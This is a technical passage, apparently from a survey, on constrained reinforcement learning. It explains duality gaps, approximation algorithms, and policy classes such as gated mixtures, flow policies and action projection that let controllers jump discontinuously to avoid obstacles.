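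These ramps all satisfy their constraints, unlike the vehicle's ramp in front of the obstacle, but their continuity reduces the reward.

An expected-cost budget also changes where the vehicle's own policy jumps. Suppose the budget is 0.1, starts are uniform between −0.8 and 0.8, and steering is measured by sideways distance. Driving straight through the obstacle incurs a cost of 0.5, and avoiding it from height $y_0$ takes $0.4-|y_0|$ of steering. Avoidance takes the most steering from the middle, so the optimal policy crashes from there, driving straight on when $|y_0|<0.16$, which covers 20% of starts, and steering clear from the rest. This removes the jump at the centre line but creates jumps at $y_0=\pm0.16$, where the sideways movement changes abruptly between 0 and 0.24.

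### Randomising and the duality gap

In a finite constrained MDP, each deterministic policy can be plotted as a point given by its expected reward and expected cost. There are finitely many of these points, and randomised policies fill the smallest convex region containing them, as Feinberg and Piunovskiy (2018) note in *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs*. If the budget lies between the costs of two corners of this region, the best feasible point can lie on the edge between them, where there may be no deterministic policy. For a machine that can only be off or at full power, the corners are (0, 0) and (1, 1), and a fair coin toss between the two settings gives the midpoint.

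It is a textbook result that deterministic policies can be suboptimal in finite constrained problems. Rozada, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs*, credit it to Ross and to Eitan Altman, whose book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) is a standard reference. Often very little randomness is enough. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (2025) proves that some mixture of two deterministic policies is optimal for any feasible task in which the policy must reach certain states under a constraint. The same holds if the policy must also avoid other states.

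Randomising also makes the Lagrangian method exact, at least in principle. For any multiplier $\lambda\ge0$, the largest value of the Lagrangian is an upper bound on the reward of every feasible policy, because the penalty term never lowers the score of a policy that is within budget. The dual problem is to find the $\lambda$ that makes this bound as low as possible. The duality gap is the difference between the lowest bound and the best feasible reward. For the machine without a state,

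$$\max_a\big[a^2-\lambda(a-\tfrac12)\big]=\max\big(\tfrac{\lambda}{2},\;1-\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\big),$$

where the first term comes from $a=0$ and the second from $a=1$. The bound is lowest at $\lambda=1$, where it equals 1/2. The gap is therefore zero for randomised policies and 1/4 for deterministic ones.

Let $P(b)$ be the best expected reward with a budget of $b$ between 0 and 1. Randomised policies give $P(b)=b$, and deterministic ones give $P(b)=b^2$, which is lower when $0<b<1$. The dual bound at $b$ is the height of the lowest concave curve on or above $P$. For both kinds of policy that curve is the straight line $b$, so only deterministic policies have a gap between the bound and the best reward.

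Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, prove that $P$ is concave for constrained MDPs in general if policies may randomise. They describe a policy by its occupancy measure, the discounted share of time that it spends in each state taking each action:

$$\rho(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,p(s_t=s,\,a_t=a).$$

The expected reward and expected cost are both linear in the occupancy measure $\rho$. The average of two policies' occupancy measures is the occupancy measure of a third policy, so the third policy's expected reward and cost are the averages of theirs. This makes $P$ concave. If the two policies choose different actions at a state that both visit, the third policy has to randomise there. The theorem assumes bounded rewards and Slater's condition, but does not require the policy to be continuous.

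They illustrate the result with a grid world in which an agent can cross either of two bridges and must avoid the unsafe one with 99% probability. When they maximised the Lagrangian exactly at each step, the gap effectively vanished. When they made groups of cells share a policy, the gap grew, and with very large groups the agent could not learn to reach the goal.

Limiting the policy's steepness brings back the duality gap. In the machine example with a state, policies with Lipschitz constant at most $L$ have a gap of $1/(6L)$, because the two constant policies keep the dual bound at 1/2. Full power everywhere maximises the Lagrangian when $\lambda<1$, and staying off everywhere maximises it when $\lambda>1$. The best feasible ramp does not maximise it for any $\lambda$, so training that fully maximises the Lagrangian before each change to $\lambda$ will never find that ramp. It will alternate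 between a policy that uses twice the budget and one that earns no reward.

Paternain and colleagues extend their theorem to policies with finitely many parameters, such as neural networks. The extra error is at most proportional to $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, where $\varepsilon$ bounds the gap, at the worst state, between any given policy and the network's best match to it. The gap is the total difference in action probabilities, which ranges from 0 to 2. They expect networks to make $\varepsilon$ small, but a network whose action probabilities vary continuously with the state cannot closely match a policy that jumps between two actions. On one side of the jump, the gap is at least 1, however large the network is. The error bound is then at least as large as the largest possible return, so it is uninformative. The actual loss may still be small, as the ramps show, because a steep ramp is wrong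 at only a few states. Paternain and colleagues also acknowledge that most networks in the literature cannot represent every distribution over actions, because they output only the mean of a distribution and sometimes its variance.

Zero duality gap also depends on knowing the dynamics. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) evaluates reward and cost under the worst transition probabilities in a given set, and gives an example in which a duality gap remains even with randomised policies. The worst case for the reward can differ from the worst case for the cost, so a single occupancy measure no longer determines both. The gap in this example disappears when the set contains only one model.

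### When deterministic policies are enough

Feinberg and Piunovskiy study discounted MDPs in which the initial distribution and all transition probabilities are atomless. They prove that for every policy, including those that randomise or use the past, there is a deterministic policy that depends only on the current state and has exactly the same expected reward and costs. The theorem assumes bounded rewards, finitely many costs and a fixed initial distribution.

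The proof converts one deterministic policy into another by changing its action at a few states at a time. In the machine example, lowering the threshold from $s=1$ to $s=0$ turns "always off" into "always full power". Average fuel use rises continuously from 0 to 1, so by the intermediate value theorem, some threshold gives a discontinuous policy that uses exactly the budget of 1/2. The same theorem ruled out a safe continuous policy for the vehicle. For problems with several costs, the proof uses induction on the number of costs.

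The theorem guarantees only that the policy is measurable, which is much weaker than continuity. Almost any rule one could write down is measurable, including rules with infinitely many jumps. The machine could run at full power on 500 separate stripes of states, each 0.001 wide, and still earn 1/2, as it does with one threshold. The theorem does not limit the number of jumps or keep them away from states where they might cause trouble.

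The theorem also does not guarantee that an optimal policy exists. Feinberg and Piunovskiy give an unconstrained example in which the reward equals the action $a$, which can be any number strictly between 0 and 1. Deterministic and randomised policies can both earn rewards arbitrarily close to 1, but neither can earn 1. Similarly, continuous policies for the machine can earn any amount below 1/2 but not 1/2 itself.

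Rozada and colleagues consider the atomless assumption mild because random disturbances are common in physical systems. But it excludes systems with exactly predictable dynamics, including the vehicle, even if their starts are random. Suppose a robot starts at a random position but always drives to the same dock, where it chooses the machine's power. A deterministic policy that depends only on the current state must choose the same power every time, so it earns 1/4. A deterministic policy could earn 1/2 only if its choice also depended on where the robot started.

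Real controllers also store states with limited precision, so their state spaces are finite. This reduces the reward of the best deterministic policy only slightly if no single state is too likely. With $n$ equally likely states, that policy runs the machine at full power in half of them. If $n$ is odd, it runs the machine at half power in the remaining state, which reduces reward by $1/(4n)$ compared with the coin. The loss is 1/4 for $n=1$ and about 0.00025 for $n=1001$.

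Replacing the coin-flip policy with a threshold policy also weakens the guarantee in one respect. The coin-flip policy burns 0.5 on average from every state. The threshold policy burns 0 from half of the states and 1 from the others, so it meets the budget only if the states are uniformly distributed as assumed. If they are instead uniform between 0.4 and 1, it burns 0.83 on average, while the coin-flip policy still burns 0.5.

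Rozada and colleagues use the atomless result to prove that the duality gap is also zero for deterministic policies, provided that some deterministic policy strictly satisfies the constraint. Their proof relies on the achievable combinations of reward and cost forming a convex set. The argument about occupancy measures fails here, because averaging the occupancy measures of two deterministic policies usually gives that of a randomised policy.

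Even when the duality gap is zero, finding the right multiplier does not determine the best policy. At $\lambda=1$, every policy that uses only full power and off maximises the machine's Lagrangian, including those that burn nothing and those that burn 1 unit every time, so the multiplier does not settle how often to run the machine. To deal with this, Rozada and colleagues add small quadratic terms to the Lagrangian in their gradient method, which relies on the atomless result.

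### Why finite problems are hard to solve

For a finite problem with a known model and an expected-cost budget, linear programming finds the best randomised policy efficiently, a result McMahan credits to Altman. Finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard (McMahan cites a 2000 proof by Feinberg), so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time.

The difficulty is the same as in the knapsack problem, in which someone chooses items to pack without exceeding a weight limit. Suppose a policy is choosing from three items offered in turn, with values 7, 5 and 5 and weights 6, 5 and 5, and the budget is a total weight of 10. The best randomised policy always takes the first item and takes the second with probability 0.8, for an expected value of 11 and an expected weight of 10. Rounding that probability up to 1 exceeds the budget, and rounding it down to 0 leaves a value of only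 7. The best deterministic policy skips the first item and takes the other two, for a value of 10.

Stricter constraints can remove the need to randomise, but they do not make the computation easier. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023), by McMahan and Zhu, concerns constraints that must hold at every moment of every run, such as the limit set by a car's fuel tank. If a randomised policy meets such a constraint, it does so whatever its random choices turn out to be, so one can fix those choices at their most rewarding outcome without losing any reward. For the machine, a limit of 1/2 unit on every run makes $a=1/2$ optimal, with no randomisation and no jump. However, finding the best policy under an anytime constraint is NP-complete (the corresponding yes-or-no question is among the hardest whose solutions are easy to check), even with one state and two actions. With two or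 more such constraints, even finding a feasible policy is NP-hard.

### McMahan's approximation scheme

McMahan's 2024 algorithm finds a deterministic policy that stays within budget and has an expected reward at most $\varepsilon$ below the best possible. It is a planning method, so it needs the transition probabilities, rewards and costs as input.

An MDP is usually solved by working backwards from the last step and choosing the best action in each state separately. This method can fail when there is a budget on expected cost, because all branches share the budget, even those that never meet. Suppose a robot goes to site X or site Y with equal probability. At X it can do a job worth 8 at a cost of 6, and at Y a job worth 4 at a cost of 2. If it always does the job at whichever site it reaches, its expected reward is 6 and its expected cost is 4. With a budget of 3, its best deterministic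 plan is to work at X and do nothing at Y, which gives an expected reward of 4. Whether it should work at Y therefore depends on the plan for X, even though it never visits both.

**Value demands.** McMahan turns the problem round and looks for the cheapest policy that earns a required amount. Each state $s$ gets a demand $v$, the expected reward that the policy must still earn from there. An action in this enlarged problem consists of an ordinary action $a$ and a new demand $v_{s'}$ for each possible next state $s'$, such that

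$$r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v_{s'}\ge v .$$

Once the demands are set, the branches no longer depend on one another and the algorithm can work backwards. For the robot, a demand of 4 at the start can become a demand of 8 at X and 0 at Y, which costs 3. A demand of 6 requires both jobs and costs 4. A demand of 4 is therefore the largest that costs at most 3, so 4 is the best achievable reward. The final policy is deterministic, but it depends on the current demand, which the robot must remember, as well as on the state.

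**Approximate dynamic programming over actions.** With 20 possible next states and 10 possible demands for each, there are $10^{20}$ ways to assign the demands. Even one step of the backward calculation is as hard as a knapsack problem. McMahan therefore chooses the demands one next state at a time and records only the expected reward promised so far. Partial assignments with the same total can then share the rest of the calculation.

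**Rounding.** The number of different totals can still grow exponentially, so the algorithm rounds both demands and totals down to multiples of

$$\delta=\frac{\varepsilon}{H(S+1)+1},$$

where $H$ is the number of steps and $S$ the number of states. With $H=10$, $S=20$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, $\delta$ is about 0.0005. Rounding down makes the demands easier to meet, so the resulting policy costs no more than an optimal one. The rounding errors add up over steps and states to at most $\varepsilon$ of lost reward. McMahan rounds rewards rather than costs for this reason: the error falls on performance, and the budget holds exactly.

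The running time is $O(H^7S^5A\,r_{\max}^3/\varepsilon^3)$, where $A$ is the number of actions and $r_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward. With $A=5$ and $r_{\max}=1$, the example above takes about $10^{17}$ operations before constant factors. This is far less than the number of deterministic policies that depend only on the state and the time, which is $5^{200}$, or about $10^{140}$. The result settles what is possible in polynomial time, but the bound is too large to guarantee a practical method even for problems of this size.

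The algorithm requires a cost that it can build up one time step and one next state at a time. Expected cost qualifies because it is a sum, and limits that hold in every run qualify because they use a maximum. The largest reward must also grow at most polynomially with the size of the problem. A second version rounds to a geometric scale instead, which allows much larger rewards but requires them to be nonnegative. It guarantees a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of the best reward. Neither version handles more than one constraint or a limit on the probability of exceeding a budget.

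### What later work adds

To cover those cases, McMahan (2025), in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, lets the policy exceed each limit by up to $\varepsilon$. The new algorithm gives each state a budget for future cost instead of a value demand, and it rounds costs instead of rewards. Its policy earns at least as much reward as the best feasible one. The method handles limits on probabilities, several expected-cost limits at once, and mixtures of different kinds of limit. McMahan's example is a vehicle with an anytime limit on fuel, an expected-cost limit on carbon dioxide and a limit on the probability of excessive wear.

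The effect of exceeding the limit by $\varepsilon$ depends on the constraint. If the cost counts collisions and the limit applies to every run, an $\varepsilon$ below 1 does no harm, because the total is a whole number. If the constraint lets total cost exceed $B$ with probability at most $\delta$, the algorithm ensures only that the total exceeds $B+\varepsilon$ with probability at most $\delta+\varepsilon$.

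The running time grows steeply with the number of constraints $m$. It scales as $H^{6m+1}S^{4m+2}/\varepsilon^{3m}$, times factors for the number of actions and the range of costs. With three constraints, it includes the factors $H^{19}$ and $S^{14}$. McMahan shows that some such growth is unavoidable, because even finding a policy that exceeds its limits by at most $\varepsilon$ is NP-hard if the number of constraints grows polynomially with the size of the problem.

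The 2025 method also extends to a continuous state on an interval, but it can then lose up to $\varepsilon$ of reward as well. It divides the interval into small cells and solves the resulting finite problem. The theorem assumes that rewards, costs and transition probabilities are Lipschitz in the state, but not that the policy is. For a given remaining budget, the policy is constant within each cell and can jump at every cell boundary. The vehicle violates the Lipschitz assumptions because its cost jumps at the edge of the obstacle and its next position is a deterministic function of its current one.

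These algorithms assume a known model. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) addresses the harder case where the learner does not know the transition probabilities and must limit the probability of exceeding a discounted cost budget. Whether a run will exceed its budget depends on the cost it has already accumulated, so the paper also allows history-dependent policies.

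### A learner that never settles

Requiring a deterministic policy can also stop a learning algorithm from converging. Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki (2021), in *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, seek a deterministic policy that keeps the probability of failure below a threshold from every state where this is possible, not only on average over starting states. They show that a natural learning rule for this problem can alternate between two policies forever.

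Their example has four states in a row: failure, state 1, state 2 and the goal. In state 1, the agent chooses left or right and moves that way with probability 0.7 and the opposite way with probability 0.3. In state 2, it has no choice and returns to state 1 with probability 0.7 or reaches the goal with probability 0.3. The agent loses one point per move, so choosing left has the higher return because it usually ends the run quickly by failing. The probability of failure must be at most 0.85.

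The learner tests each action by assuming that it will take that action once and follow its current policy afterwards. If the current policy is "right", going left once leads to failure with probability 0.82. This is within the limit of 0.85 and left has the better return, so the learner switches to "left". But it now goes left every time it returns to state 1, which raises the probability of failure to 0.89. Going right once and left afterwards gives 0.73, so the learner switches back to "right", and the cycle repeats. A randomised policy that goes left on about 82% of visits to state 1 would meet the limit exactly.

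To fix this, Lee and colleagues permanently exclude an action once it fails the test. In the example, "left" fails in the second round, so the learner stays with "right" from the third round onwards. But early estimates are often wrong and could permanently exclude a safe action. Lee and colleagues therefore order the tests by how far ahead they look. The first test considers only failure on the next move, which does not depend on the policy the agent follows afterwards. Each later test looks one move further ahead and can only remove actions. Because the number of actions is finite, the removals eventually stop.

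Lee and colleagues compared the two rules on a larger grid world with a cliff, where each move goes in the chosen direction with probability 0.5 and in a random direction otherwise. For a wide range of thresholds around 0.8, the ordinary rule kept switching and wrongly classified its policy as safe. The rule with permanent exclusions, using a horizon of 15 moves, settled and stayed within the limit. However, it can be overly cautious, and its constraint covers only failures within its horizon. It also needs a model of the environment and a finite set of states, and the paper leaves its extension to neural networks for future work.

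## Policy classes that can jump

A policy can jump if it uses ordinary networks with continuous outputs to compute several candidate actions and then executes only one of them, even though each network alone cannot jump.

### Hard and soft choices

Suppose the vehicle's network outputs two candidate lateral speeds, 0.5 and −0.5, and a probability for each. The probability of the upward candidate is $\sigma(10y)$, with $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ as before. The candidates and their probabilities are continuous in $y$.

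With hard gating, the vehicle always executes the more probable candidate (an argmax). It steers at 0.5 when $y>0$ and at −0.5 when $y<0$, so it gets past the obstacle from every start. At $y=0$ the two candidates tie, and software typically takes the first one in the list, which is also safe.

Soft gating executes the average of the candidates, weighted by their probabilities:

$$u=0.5\,\sigma(10y)-0.5\,\big(1-\sigma(10y)\big)=0.5\tanh(5y).$$

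This policy is again continuous. At $y=0.01$ it steers at only 0.025, far from both candidates, and the vehicle crashes from every start within about 0.059 of the centre line, or 7% of uniform starts.

The vehicle could also sample one of the candidates. If it samples once and holds that speed until it reaches the obstacle, it is always safe. If it instead samples again every 0.1 time units, starting from $y=0$, the first choice moves it by 0.05, which raises the probability of choosing the same side again to only 62%. It therefore often turns back, and it hits the front of the obstacle in about 46% of runs, even though each individual action is a good one.

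A hard choice between two candidates makes a policy safe only if both are safe where the choice changes. If the two probabilities were equal at $y=0.7$ instead of at 0, a vehicle starting at 0.65 would steer down at 0.5 and arrive at 0.15, in the middle of the obstacle.

The number of candidates also limits where the jumps can be. The drone approaching a drum does best to fly straight outward from the drum's axis, so the best directions for starts near the axis cover the full circle. Two continuous candidates can supply only about two directions there. A policy that flies up from the upper half of the disc of starts and down from the lower half is safe, but it jumps along a line across the whole disc, whereas the best policy jumps at a single point.

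### How MUPO learns the candidates and the choice

Zou and colleagues propose a training method for such policies, called multimodal policy optimization, or MUPO. Its policy is a Gaussian mixture:

$$\pi(u\mid x)=\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i(x)\,\mathcal N\big(u;\,\mu_i(x),\,s_i^2(x)\big).$$

Each component $i$ has a mean action $\mu_i$, a spread $s_i$ and a gate probability $w_i$, all of which are network outputs. The experiments use $k=2$ components. During training, the vehicle samples its actions from the mixture. After training, it executes the mean of the component with the highest gate probability, so its action can jump when a different component's gate probability becomes the highest.

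A hard choice is difficult to train directly because a small change in the gate probabilities usually leaves the chosen component the same, so the executed action has zero gradient with respect to those probabilities. MUPO avoids this by training the whole mixture, whose probabilities vary smoothly with the gates. As a result, the trained policy differs slightly from the deployed one. The critic, the network that predicts returns, is trained for a vehicle that samples a component at each step and may switch between them, so it may undervalue states near the centre line.

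MUPO uses spectral normalisation to cap the network's Lipschitz constant so that no single component can learn the switch on its own as a steep ramp. If one could, the gate would be unnecessary.

MUPO takes its critic from DSAC and models the distribution of returns as Gaussian. Zou and colleagues argue that a policy with several distinct actions makes returns vary widely, and that learning the distribution of returns reduces the usual overestimation.

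The safety constraint enters only through the reward. MUPO subtracts a fixed penalty $C$ whenever the state is forbidden:

$$\tilde r(x,u)=r(x,u)-C\quad\text{if } h(x)>0 .$$

The critic's mean prediction $Q(x,u)$ then defines a target distribution over actions, proportional to $\exp(Q(x,u)/\alpha)$. Actions with higher predicted values are more probable, and the temperature $\alpha$ controls how strongly the distribution favors them. In front of the obstacle, the target has two peaks, one for passing on each side, and training fits the mixture to this target.

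Whether the mixture finds both peaks depends on the measure of mismatch between the policy and the target. Suppose the peaks are at 0.5 and −0.5, equally tall, each with standard deviation 0.05, and the policy covers only the upper one. The reverse KL divergence averages over the policy's own actions, all of which are good, so it is only $\log 2$, or about 0.69. The forward KL divergence averages over the target's actions, half of which the policy almost never takes, so it is about 99. Minimizing reverse KL alone can therefore leave both components on the same peak, whereas minimizing forward KL moves one to the other peak. With only one Gaussian, forward KL would be harmful, because the best fit to both peaks is a wide Gaussian centred at 0, the action that heads towards the obstacle.

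MUPO minimises the reverse divergence plus $\lambda$ times the forward one. Estimating the forward term requires samples from the target, which has no simple sampling formula. Zou and colleagues suggest Langevin sampling, which repeatedly moves an action uphill on $Q$ and adds random noise. Because accurate samples are hard to get, they lower $\lambda$ from 1 to 0 during training.

The component with the highest gate probability may not have the best action, because a gate probability reflects how much of the target's probability lies under a peak, which depends on the peak's width as well as its height. With $\alpha=0.2$, an action that is better by 0.1 gives a peak about 1.65 times as tall. If that peak is half as wide, as it might be for a shorter route through a narrow gap, it holds only 45% of the probability, and the policy takes the other route. The policy then loses some reward, but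 this is harmless if both routes are safe.

MUPO's main weakness is its penalty. Zou and colleagues state that a sufficiently large $C$ ensures convergence to a policy that satisfies the constraints, but they do not prove this for MUPO, and their list of settings gives no value for $C$. The objective also averages over starts. The steep ramp with $K=10$ crashes from about one start in 9,000, so a penalty of 1,000 per crash would lower its average return by only 0.11. This gives training only a weak signal to correct such a small error, whether it comes from a ramp or from a gate that switches in slightly the wrong place. Their proof that continuous policies fail on some tasks does not imply that a learned policy with a jump succeeds.

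### MUPO's simulations and robot trial

Zou and colleagues tested MUPO on both simulated driving tasks, Bypass (the stationary obstacle) and Encounter (the vehicle approaching from the left). They compared it with DSAC and soft actor-critic (SAC), an older algorithm of the same family, both with continuous policies. SAC got less reward than MUPO and DSAC. Random tests during training did not reveal the continuous policies' failures.

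A plot of the first action against the starting position showed the difference. In Bypass, all three policies steered left from the left side of the road and right from the right. In Encounter, all three accelerated if the car started far enough ahead and braked if it started behind. For starts in the middle, SAC and DSAC interpolated between the two actions, which in Bypass means driving straight on, while MUPO switched from one to the other. The earlier test from starts a centimetre apart showed the same difference.

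In the warehouse robot trial, MUPO avoided the obstacle from the centre as well as from the sides. Zou and colleagues do not report the number of runs, so the trial shows that MUPO can do this but not how often it fails.

This is good evidence that MUPO can learn a jump on tasks of this kind. MUPO uses the same type of critic as DSAC, so the critic alone does not explain the difference in their results. But there are no experiments that remove one ingredient at a time, so it is unclear how much the forward KL term or the cap on steepness contributes.

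The experiments are weaker evidence about safety because SAC and DSAC are general-purpose algorithms. Zou and colleagues did not compare MUPO with Lagrangian methods, constrained policy optimisation or a safety filter, although they could have trained all of these on the same tasks. Where a jump is optimal but not forced, a dedicated safety method might have found a safe continuous policy. Zou and colleagues have published their code, but no independent replication of MUPO appears to have been published.

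### Earlier mixtures of experts

Tang and Hauser (2018) used hard gating for this purpose before MUPO, in *Discontinuity-Sensitive Optimal Control Learning by Mixture of Experts*. They computed optimal trajectories for many starting conditions, then trained networks on these to predict the whole trajectory for a new starting condition. A tracking controller followed the predicted trajectory.

One of their tasks is to swing a pendulum upright. It can get there by turning either way, so the final angle can differ by a full turn between two nearby starts. A single network predicted final angles in between, where the pendulum is not upright. Tang and Hauser instead sorted the trajectories into clusters, trained a separate network (an expert) on each cluster, and trained a classifier to pick the expert. They tried several ways of clustering and training:

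| Model | Prediction error | Successes in 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.046 | 717 |
| Experts and classifier trained together from random weights | 0.035 | 829 |
| Trained separately, 3 clusters by final angle | 0.030 | 998 |
| Trained separately, 3 automatic clusters | 0.039 | 970 |
| Trained separately, 4 automatic clusters | 0.029 | 1,000 |
| Trained separately, 10 automatic clusters | 0.051 | 1,000 |
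| Clusters by final angle, then retrained with hard gating | 0.027 | 941 |
| Clusters by final angle, then retrained with soft gating | 0.028 | 896 |
| The same, with sharper soft gating | 0.026 | 969 |

Prediction error is a poor guide to success here. The model with ten clusters never failed, although it has the largest error in the table. Retraining all the parts together lowered the error in every case but made the pendulum fail more often.

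Averaging explains both results. Suppose the right answer is either 0.5 or −0.5 and the classifier cannot determine which. Guessing a side gives a squared error of 0 or 1, which averages 0.5, while predicting 0 always gives 0.25. Training that minimises squared error therefore favours 0, even though it is never the right answer. A wrong guess does much less harm in practice, because the expert it selects still produces a complete manoeuvre, and the two manoeuvres have about the same cost near the boundary.

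Retraining reintroduces averaging even under hard gating. The classifier sometimes routes examples to the expert for the other side of the boundary, and that expert's output shifts towards the middle to fit them. The classifier gets no gradient, so retraining cannot correct its errors.

On a car-parking task, the single network succeeded in 6,729 of 10,000 runs and the experts succeeded in 9,975. With automatic clustering, the experts' successes fell to 9,413, so their success rate depends on how the clusters are chosen.

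In the task closest to the vehicle's, a quadcopter flies around a sphere with a radius of 1 to 5. Tang and Hauser grouped the trajectories into eight clusters by the direction in which the sphere pushed them aside. The single network's trajectories cut into the sphere by 0.315 on average at their deepest point. The experts reduced this to 0.043 with these eight clusters and to 0.167 with automatic ones. A hard choice between experts settles which side to take, but each expert must still be accurate enough to clear the obstacle. The experts' trajectories still grazed the sphere, so Tang and Hauser recommend adding a margin to the obstacle or a separate collision-avoidance step.

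In *MPC-Net*, Carius, Farshidian and Hutter (2020) used a mixture of up to eight experts with soft gating to control a four-legged walking robot. They trained it on the output of model predictive control, which re-solves an optimisation problem at every step. The trained network ran in 0.125 ms, while an update of the original controller took 38 ms.

They chose a mixture because an obstacle may be equally easy to pass on either side, and they warn that a single network that interpolates between the two "can be catastrophic". But their policy executes a weighted average of the experts' actions, so it is continuous and can interpolate too. Their training loss scores each expert separately and then weights the scores, which encourages the experts to specialise but does not score the averaged action.

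Averaging actions was harmless for walking because the quadratic costs make the score a convex function of the action, so the average of several actions scores at least as well as the average of their scores. But if a vehicle must steer round an obstacle at one lateral speed, there are two good ranges of speed with a bad one between them, and the average can fall in the bad one.

The mixture violated constraints less than a single network of similar size. The constraints require a lifted foot to exert no force and a planted foot not to move. The robot switched experts exactly when its feet changed contact with the ground. The experiment supports using specialised experts, but it does not test whether soft gating can select one of two alternatives.

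Sharp gating is better for execution, but Carius and colleagues also found that it can make training harder. With the usual softmax function, an unlucky start to training could leave some experts unused, and those experts then received no updates. They got more consistent results with a gentler gate.

### Scoring the actions

A policy can also jump without a gate if it gives every action a score and executes the best one. Deep Q-networks (DQN) do this for a fixed list of actions, and training fits each score to the reward received plus the best score at the next state. The scores vary continuously, but the policy jumps where the top two cross. Near that point the two scores are almost equal, so a small error can change which action is chosen.

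Running a DQN takes only one pass through the network, but choosing from a list of actions makes control coarse. If the list has nine lateral speeds spread evenly from −1 to 1, a vehicle starting on the centre line must use at least 0.5 to get past, although 0.4 would be enough. Finer lists quickly become too long when there are several controls. Even nine settings for each of the 24 controls on Carius and colleagues' robot would give about $8\times10^{22}$ combinations.

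Energy-based policies, also called implicit policies, avoid the list. Their network takes a state and an action together and outputs a score, and the policy searches for the action with the highest score. A simple example is

$$Q(y,u)=-(u^2-0.25)^2+0.1\,y\,u .$$

This function is smooth. It has peaks near $u=0.5$ and $u=-0.5$, and the second term makes the peak near $0.5$ slightly higher when $y>0$ and the peak near $-0.5$ slightly higher when $y<0$. The best action therefore jumps from near $-0.5$ to near $0.5$ as $y$ increases through $0$.

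SAC, DSAC and MUPO all start from this kind of score, which their critics learn from rewards. SAC and DSAC then fit a single Gaussian to the score to avoid searching at every step, and this fit removes their ability to jump.

Sampling from $\exp(Q/\alpha)$ instead of taking the maximum brings back the problem of alternating sides. At $y=0.01$ with $\alpha=0.001$, the policy almost never samples an action near 0, but it steers down 27% of the time.

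A search that takes a fixed number of uphill steps from $u=0$ also removes the jump, because its result is a continuous function of the state. Close to the centre line, the slope at $u=0$ is only $0.1y$, so a short search returns a speed near 0, which is one of the worst available. To jump, the policy has to compare separate candidates, for example by searching from both ends of the range and keeping the better result. That takes many evaluations of the network for every action.

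### Diffusion and flow policies

Many recent robot policies generate actions from random noise. *Beyond Noise Steering* (2026) describes the two main kinds: diffusion policies, which remove noise from an action step by step, and flow policies, which continuously transform noise into an action.

Pan and colleagues train flow policies by pairing a demonstrated action $a$ with a random noise value $z$, picking a point $ta+(1-t)z$ on the line between them, and training the network to output the direction $a-z$ at that point. To act, the policy draws a new $z$ and follows the network's directions from $t=0$ to $t=1$ in nine steps, each of which takes one pass through the network.

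The noise $z$ determines which side the vehicle steers towards. Suppose half of the demonstrations from the centre line steer at 0.5 and half at −0.5. A clearly positive $z$ then ends up near 0.5 and a clearly negative one near −0.5. But the final action is a continuous function of $z$, so some draws in between go straight on. Even if the network has learned the average direction at every point exactly, about 1.8% of draws end up at speeds between −0.4 and 0.4 when it takes nine equal steps, and the vehicle crashes if it holds such a speed. More steps reduce this share.

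Removing the noise by setting $z=0$ makes matters worse, because by symmetry it produces a speed of exactly 0, which would send the vehicle into the obstacle. Pan and colleagues found that setting $z=0$ worked about as well as sampling on three benchmarks, with success rates of 0.97, 0.99 and 0.78, compared with 0.97, 0.99 and 0.80 for sampling. But their policies had not learned two separate clusters of actions on those benchmarks, so $z=0$ could not produce an action between clusters.

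The earlier argument about noisy actions also applies to these policies. Once the random draws are fixed, the action is continuous in the state, so for every sequence of draws some starting state leads to a crash. Generative policies that build actions from discrete tokens are an exception, because the chosen token can jump from one value to another as the state changes.

Drawing new noise at every step can also make the vehicle alternate between sides, as with the sampled mixture above. Pan and colleagues did not test this, but they note that robot policies often output a short sequence of actions and execute it before taking a new observation. If the sequence is long enough to take the vehicle clear of the centre line, a single draw determines which side it takes.

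A flow policy can make a true jump if it keeps a fixed set of noise values, computes an action from each and lets a critic pick the best. With 64 values and nine steps, each action takes 576 passes. Zou and colleagues also object to the computation diffusion models need: these models can represent more distributions than a Gaussian mixture, but finding the most probable action takes a lot of computation. They cite Zheng and colleagues' (2024) diffusion method for safe learning from recorded data but did not test MUPO against it. Pan and colleagues' two-step policy needs less computation and roughly matches flow policies on their benchmarks, but it uses no noise when it acts, so it is continuous.

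### Projection onto separate intervals

Projection replaces an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. When the safe actions form separate intervals, projection can turn a continuous policy into a discontinuous one.

Suppose the vehicle holds one lateral speed, between −1 and 1, until it reaches the obstacle. From height $y$, a speed is safe if it is at least $0.4-y$ or at most $-0.4-y$. Suppose also that the policy always proposes 0. At $y=0.1$ the nearest safe speeds are 0.3 and −0.5, so projection gives 0.3, and at $y=-0.1$ it gives −0.3. This matches the least-steering policy at each start. Because the proposal is constant, the jump comes entirely from the gap between the two safe intervals. From starts above 0.6 the lower interval disappears, so projection cannot send the vehicle to a side it cannot reach.

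The nearest safe action is not always the best, since a slightly larger turn may lead to a much shorter route. The master's thesis *Dynamic interval restrictions on action spaces in deep reinforcement learning* (Grams, 2023) compares several alternatives. Its agent moves towards a goal in fixed-length steps and chooses an angle for each, and the simulator provides the range of angles that would avoid a collision.

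His own method, MPS-TD3, runs the policy network once for each allowed interval and scales each output to fit its interval. A critic then picks the best candidate, so the policy is again a hard choice among continuous candidates. The extra passes take time, although they can run in parallel. Training updates the networks using only the executed action.

Another method needs only one pass. It joins the safe intervals end to end, scales a single output to their combined length and then separates them again. If the safe speeds run from −1 to −0.4 and from 0.4 to 1, the speed jumps from −0.4 to 0.4 when the output moves past the halfway point.

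Grams trained these methods with moving obstacles and then tested them in 240 runs with 14 randomly placed obstacles:

| Method | Goal reached | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| One candidate per interval (MPS-TD3) | 99.2% | 21.1 |
| Joined intervals | 99.2% | 17.6 |
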